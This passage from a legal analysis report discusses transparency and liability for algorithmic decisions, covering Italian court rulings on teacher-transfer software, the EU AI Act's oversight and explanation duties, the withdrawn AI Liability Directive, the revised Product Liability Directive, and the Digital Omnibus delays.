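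According to the regional news outlet Molise Tabloid, computing experts from two universities in Rome examined the code for the union and reported many anomalies, which left little doubt that the program had caused errors in the transfers. Their report was also one side's account, but the ministry could check it against the same code. In June 2019 the court again ordered access to source code, this time for the software behind the written tests in a competition for head teachers, according to La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Sì al diritto di accesso all'algoritmo di calcolo del software* (2019).

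The teacher transfer program was a good candidate for openness because it used facts that the ministry could verify, and teachers could hardly cheat by reading the code. Software that selects taxpayers for audit would be harder to release, since tax evaders could use the code to avoid being selected. A court might prefer to show that code only to an expert bound to secrecy.

### Does discretion matter?

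Italian administrative law distinguishes discretionary acts from acts whose content the law fixes in advance, such as a permit that an authority must grant to anyone who meets the conditions. TAR Lazio found automation acceptable for fixed acts. It counted the transfers as fixed because, although complicated, they depended on objective facts.

Noto La Diega takes the ruling to mean that public bodies may not automate discretionary decisions, and as support for the claim that algorithms cannot replace human decision-makers. The judges were more cautious. They observed that most scholars consider discretion incompatible with automation, but suggested that the test might instead be whether anyone can reconstruct how the program reached its decision. They left the question open because the transfers involved no discretion.

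Noto La Diega's reading also creates a problem for their own theory. They hold that applying a rule always requires interpretation and that interpretation always involves discretion. If so, a ban on automating discretionary decisions would cover every decision a public body makes, including the transfers. The 2018 article doesn't resolve this. In one paragraph, Noto La Diega rejects a complete ban on AI in discretionary matters, asks for some human involvement beforehand, and then states that public bodies may not use AI when exercising discretion.

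Italy's highest administrative court later shared the doubt about the distinction between fixed acts and those requiring judgment, but drew the opposite conclusion. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) also concerned the 2016 transfers. A lower court had ruled for a group of teachers, partly because the ministry had left the whole job to an unknown algorithm. The higher court upheld the result but rejected much of the reasoning. It saw no reason to confine algorithms to fixed acts, and questioned whether the distinction still made sense, because every exercise of public authority involves some checking and judgment. It thought automation should be encouraged for routine procedures, since it saves time and excludes negligent or dishonest officials.

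In return, the Consiglio di Stato imposed three conditions:

- People must be able to know that an algorithm is involved and understand its logic. The authority has to disclose who made it, how it reaches decisions and which data it uses, and must translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it.
- A human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.
- The algorithm must not discriminate.

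The court also rejected suppliers' claims to confidentiality, reasoning that a company that lets its software be used to exercise public authority accepts the transparency that comes with it. This supports Noto La Diega's view that trade secrets should not block access. Nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts, and that alone invalidated the ministry's procedure.

Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, treats these principles as the second phase of Italian case law, after one concerned with discretion. Legislators then wrote them into the Public Contracts Code of 2023. This approach is better for people affected by a decision than the rule Noto La Diega drew from the 2017 case. They don't have to prove that the decision was discretionary, and the decision may be annulled if the authority cannot explain its program. They still need more than access to the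 source code. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico e il ruolo del responsabile*, an article on automated recruitment, also argues that the code alone does not satisfy the principle of transparency.

Italy's AI law, Law no 132 of 2025, is closer to Noto La Diega's position on human decision-makers. Public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible. In the courts, only judges may interpret and apply the law and assess facts and evidence.

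However, calling a system "support" may also reduce scrutiny. Benelli (2025), in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, quotes a ruling in which the Consiglio di Stato distinguished algorithmic decisions from software that merely assists a human, which it regarded as an ordinary office aid. An authority could try to claim this lighter scrutiny even if its staff accept every recommendation the software makes.

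### Which route should a person take?

Noto La Diega concludes that people should use data protection law if an algorithmic decision relies on personal data. If it does not, they should make a freedom of information request to a public body, or use intellectual property exceptions against a private company.

The woman whose bank refused her a loan online should therefore use data protection law, although after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* she may get an explanation but not the algorithm.

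The rule works less well for the teachers. Their transfers involved personal data, so under the rule they would now turn to the GDPR, but they got the source code through freedom of information. Someone in their position should use both, as Noto La Diega's own call for an integrated approach implies.

Suppose a builder's company bids for a public contract and a program ranks the bids by price and delivery time. Prices and delivery times are not personal data, so the builder should make a freedom of information request. In Italy she has a direct interest in the outcome and a good chance of obtaining the code. Her chances would be worse in Britain, where a public body can withhold a trade secret without showing that its release would cause harm. Noto La Diega thinks British law tends to favour owners of intellectual property.

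The third person owns a bakery and runs it as a limited company. A bank's software refuses the company a loan based on its turnover, without using any data about her. Under the rule, she can rely only on the intellectual property exceptions, but these give her no right to study the bank's program because she has no copy of it. She needs the bank to give reasons for its decision, and none of the three routes obliges it to.

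## Does the EU AI Act deliver the accountability they call for?

The legal routes in the 2018 article all begin after a person has received a decision. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, by contrast imposes duties on companies before their systems can do harm. Lawyers call such rules ex-ante, as opposed to ex-post rules, such as the right to sue for compensation, which apply after harm has happened.

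The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, including some forms of social scoring. Among the systems it allows, high-risk ones face the strictest duties. Some of these are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The others serve sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruiting staff, scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and helping judges to interpret the law. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter duties, mainly to tell people that AI is involved, and most other systems are subject to almost none.

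A company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions and monitor the results. A bank that scores loan applicants must also assess the likely effects on their fundamental rights before it first uses the system.

The Act therefore covers the woman whose bank refused her a loan online, assuming that the software counts as AI. It does not cover the bakery company, because the credit category includes only natural persons. It probably doesn't cover the Italian teachers either, because it applies to software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules people have written. Noto La Diega's objections in 2018 covered both kinds of software.

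### Can anyone foresee the harm?

Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) argue in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* that the Act is not enough to make AI companies accountable. Bezerra, a lecturer in AI and data science at Stirling, wrote the section on the technology, and Noto La Diega wrote the legal sections.

Noto La Diega and Bezerra first argue, drawing on work by Martin Kretschmer and colleagues, that the Act sets companies the "impossible task" of predicting how a system will affect fundamental rights. Companies can also sidestep this approach by shifting liability to others in their contracts. They add that product safety rules have never prevented all harm, or nobody would ever sue. That is true, but it shows only that society also needs rules that apply after harm occurs. They accept this, and they want liability partly because it would push companies to take the Act's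 safety duties seriously.

Ex-ante rules are most useful when victims cannot detect the harm themselves. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) describes how the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefits. It disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. A family could not have seen the pattern from a single tax office letter, but testing the system on many files could have revealed it before anyone used the system. Compensation also could not give those children back their years at home. So "impossible" is too strong for systems with one defined task, although it fairly describes some general-purpose ones.

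Their second criticism concerns generative AI. The Commission drafted the Act for narrow systems, each with a particular use, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models late in the process. Noto La Diega and Bezerra call this "clumsy" and think legislators should have rewritten the Act from scratch. Bezerra explains that the difficulty arises because a large language model can perform tasks it was not trained to do, so its developer cannot list its uses in advance.

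But they go too far when they suggest that the Act has abandoned its risk-based approach and that generative AI is now at its core. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, still describes the approach as risk-based after the 2026 amendments. The late addition of generative AI also matters less than it may seem for decisions about individuals. A bank that builds its loan assessor on a language model, for example, is still scoring creditworthiness, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

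The third complaint is that the Act does not properly define "high-risk". Instead, it lists high-risk systems and exempts some of them, but not those that profile people. A provider can decide that its own listed system is not high-risk, and the Commission can change the criteria later. This leaves borderline cases uncertain. But a list is easier to apply than an abstract definition, and a system that profiles individual loan applicants cannot use the exemptions.

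The fourth and most important criticism is that the Act leaves out liability. People can complain to the authorities, who can fine a company that breaks the Act, but the Act itself gives victims no right to compensation.

### Why responsible AI needs liability

"Responsible AI" usually refers to voluntary standards and recommendations for developing and using AI well. Noto La Diega and Bezerra argue that it means little unless someone is held responsible for the harm AI causes. They turn to tort law, which lets people sue whoever harmed them, even without a contract between them. Liability compensates victims and gives companies a financial reason to be careful.

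The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have left each country's law of fault largely in place, and fault usually means a breach of a duty of care. The directive's purpose was to make fault-based claims easier to prove, through one rule on disclosing evidence and another on causation.

The disclosure rule is the part closest to Noto La Diega's earlier work. Suppose that our loan applicant suspects that a provider trained the scoring software on faulty data, and that the refusal cost her money. She would have proceeded as follows:

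1. She asks the provider or the bank for evidence about the system. If she has not yet sued, she can go to court only after a refusal.
2. She asks a national court for a disclosure order, and identifies a specific high-risk system that she suspects of causing the damage.
3. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. If she has already sued, she must also have made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.
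4. The court orders only what is necessary and proportionate to support the claim. It weighs the legitimate interests of all parties, including trade secrets, and can impose confidentiality.
5. If the defendant disobeys, the court presumes the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant can still rebut this.

A claimant could also ask the court to make a company preserve evidence, but someone who had not yet sued could not.

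### Why they found the disclosure rule weak

Noto La Diega and Bezerra think victims would struggle at the second and third steps. Many companies may have contributed data, a model or an application, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. The applicant may not know which of them to approach or which system scored her. The rule therefore requires her to have some of the information she is going to court to obtain. The objection is strong, although a court could have weakened it by setting a low threshold for plausibility.

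They also object that the rule covers only high-risk systems. This limit matters little for credit scores, but it would exclude someone harmed by a chatbot that is not listed as high-risk. They see no reason for a victim's rights to depend on the system's level of risk, because the harm has already occurred by the time she sues.

The fourth step worries them most, because companies could use intellectual property, or simply their control over the information, to make the rule ineffective. They prefer American practice, in which a party that withholds privileged information must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to challenge the claim. That safeguard would have been a useful addition. But American practice differs less from Europe's than they suggest, since US federal courts also limit disclosure to what is proportionate and can shield trade secrets with protective orders.

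A defendant might also ignore the order, wait for the court to apply the presumption, and only then produce evidence to rebut it. The presumption would not help if a company outside the lawsuit held the evidence.

### From a presumption to strict liability

Even with the evidence, the applicant would have had to link the company's fault to her loss. The second rule would have let a court presume that the fault had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one. She would first have had to establish the fault, show that this influence was reasonably likely, and prove that the output had caused her damage. Only the breach of a duty directly intended to prevent that damage would have counted as fault. Failing to keep the documents the AI Act requires would therefore not have triggered the presumption, which is a serious weakness for anyone who cares about transparency.

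The three further limits that Noto La Diega and Bezerra count applied to different cases, so their conclusion that a claimant faced six requirements overstates the burden. The requirement that the court find causation "excessively difficult" to prove applied only to systems that were not high-risk. For a high-risk system, the defendant could defeat the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. The third limit protected people who used AI for personal purposes. Noto La Diega and Bezerra's complaint that the proposal favoured providers of high-risk systems over others is therefore doubtful.

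They would prefer strict liability, which requires proof that the AI caused the harm but not that anyone was at fault. Their main reason is that AI increasingly behaves in ways its developers cannot predict. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, it is hard to say that anyone breached a duty to prevent it, so the victim gets nothing under a fault rule. They consider this problem especially pressing for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

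Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, objected that one general-purpose model might support a thousand applications, of which only one is high-risk. Noto La Diega and Bezerra reply that the developer could escape liability by proving that the harm came from an event outside its control. They also suggest a defence for risks that were scientifically unknowable. But if strict liability is needed because nobody can foresee some harms, a broad exception for unforeseeable harms would leave the same victims without compensation. The proposal works only if courts treat an AI system's unpredictable behaviour as the developer's risk.

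Noto La Diega and Bezerra do not discuss how strict liability would also affect transparency. The applicant would not have to examine the company's conduct, but she could then receive compensation without ever learning why the software rejected her. The 2018 article argued that she should be able to contest the decision and have a human reconsider it, and compensation would not give her either.

### The case for a smaller reform

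The Commission chose a limited directive partly because businesses opposed strict liability. Noto La Diega and Bezerra rightly answer that the views of the companies a law is meant to restrain should not decide the matter. Citizens, consumer groups and academics had overwhelmingly supported strict liability, and in its impact assessment the Commission itself expected the benefits to outweigh moderate compliance costs.

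But the Commission also had better reasons. National laws define fault and damage differently, and the EU has no general power to harmonise tort law. The directive would have let countries keep rules that were more generous to victims, and the Commission would have reconsidered strict liability after five years. Noto La Diega and Bezerra think differences between countries are a reason to harmonise. They also expect AI to become so common that harmonising liability for AI would in effect harmonise tort law as a whole. That makes their proposal more ambitious, but it also makes it harder to avoid the question of whether the EU has the power to adopt it.

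Some also argue that existing law can cope. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues legal statements on new technology, published one on liability for AI harms. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce concluded that English law is flexible and has often accommodated disruptive technology. That flexibility helps a judge who has the facts, but it helps less when someone cannot find out which company's system harmed her.

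### The directive fails

Noto La Diega and Bezerra wanted the EU to scrap the proposed AI Liability Directive and start again, but the Commission withdrew it without proposing a replacement. In July 2024 the Commission had tried to rescue the proposal by sending Parliament and the member states a version that matched the final AI Act and gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In February 2025 it announced that it would probably withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary, and that the withdrawal became official in October 2025. Most members of the Legal Affairs Committee declined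 to challenge it, according to MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

This history can support either side. If governments would not agree even to a modest directive, they would hardly have accepted strict liability for all AI. But the directive's modesty did little to help it, since it was withdrawn anyway. Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the withdrawal leaves companies with 27 different national regimes, the fragmentation that Noto La Diega and Bezerra wanted to end.

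Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes that the Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive on the same day as the withdrawn directive, and that the EU adopted it in October 2024. The revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove fault, but they must generally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

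Its disclosure rule is in some ways better than the one that failed. A claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant whether or not the system is high-risk, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the court must consider trade secrets, and only someone who has already sued can use the rule.

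For people affected by algorithmic decisions, the greater problem is that the directive covers only some kinds of harm. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. Under its recitals, purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software can therefore use the new disclosure rule, but our loan applicant cannot. She can still seek compensation under the GDPR if the bank broke that law, or under national law.

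Besides compensation, ex-post remedies include orders from regulators. In January 2026 Noto La Diega commented on the use of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to remove women's clothes in pictures on X, including pictures of people who appeared to be minors. According to the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, Noto La Diega said that EU law allows authorities to order platforms to change or switch off such a feature, and that large fines are likely if they don't. Such an order can protect people who would never sue, but only if a regulator decides to act.

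### Oversight, explanation and secrecy in the Act

With the directive gone, more depends on the AI Act itself. Three of its provisions relate directly to what Noto La Diega asked for in 2018. Noto La Diega and Bezerra's 2024 article does not compare them with those demands, so the comparison here is this report's own.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. For courts, a recital states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, which is close to the 2018 article's conclusion.

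This duty is more detailed than the GDPR's right to human intervention, but it covers design and staffing. It does not guarantee that a human will decide each case, and it gives the applicant no right to a review.

Article 86 gives her a right of her own to an explanation from an organisation that bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human made the final decision, so the bank could not avoid it by pointing to an employee who approved the score. In this respect, Article 86 addresses Noto La Diega's concern about nominal human involvement better than Article 22 of the GDPR does. The right applies only where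 EU law does not already provide one.

However, Article 86 does not entitle her to the algorithm, and the bank writes the explanation. Busuioc and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the original material, from communication, in which whoever holds the information decides how to describe it. They argue that without an external check, the description is open to manipulation. Their criticism of the draft also applies to Article 86 in the final text. Someone relying on Article 86 alone could not discover a mismatch like the one between CK's profile and what Dun & Bradstreet told her.

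Article 78 requires authorities and others who apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. The Act lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system in some circumstances, but if the applicant complains to an authority, that authority cannot simply pass the code on to her. Article 78 does not stop a court from ordering a company to disclose evidence in a lawsuit, but without the AI Liability Directive, she has to rely on other law to obtain that order.

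### The duties arrive late

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law separate from the unfinished changes to the GDPR, came into force (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

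That is a reasonable ground for some delay, since companies cannot easily follow a broad duty on data quality or oversight without knowing what will satisfy it. The procedure is harder to defend. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, experts and organisations objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticises the changes from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time.

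The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 are among the postponed provisions. Article 78, on confidentiality, has applied since August 2025, according to the timetable quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), so it takes effect 28 months before those duties. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since authorities need confidentiality rules before they start collecting confidential information.

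It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, the loan applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.
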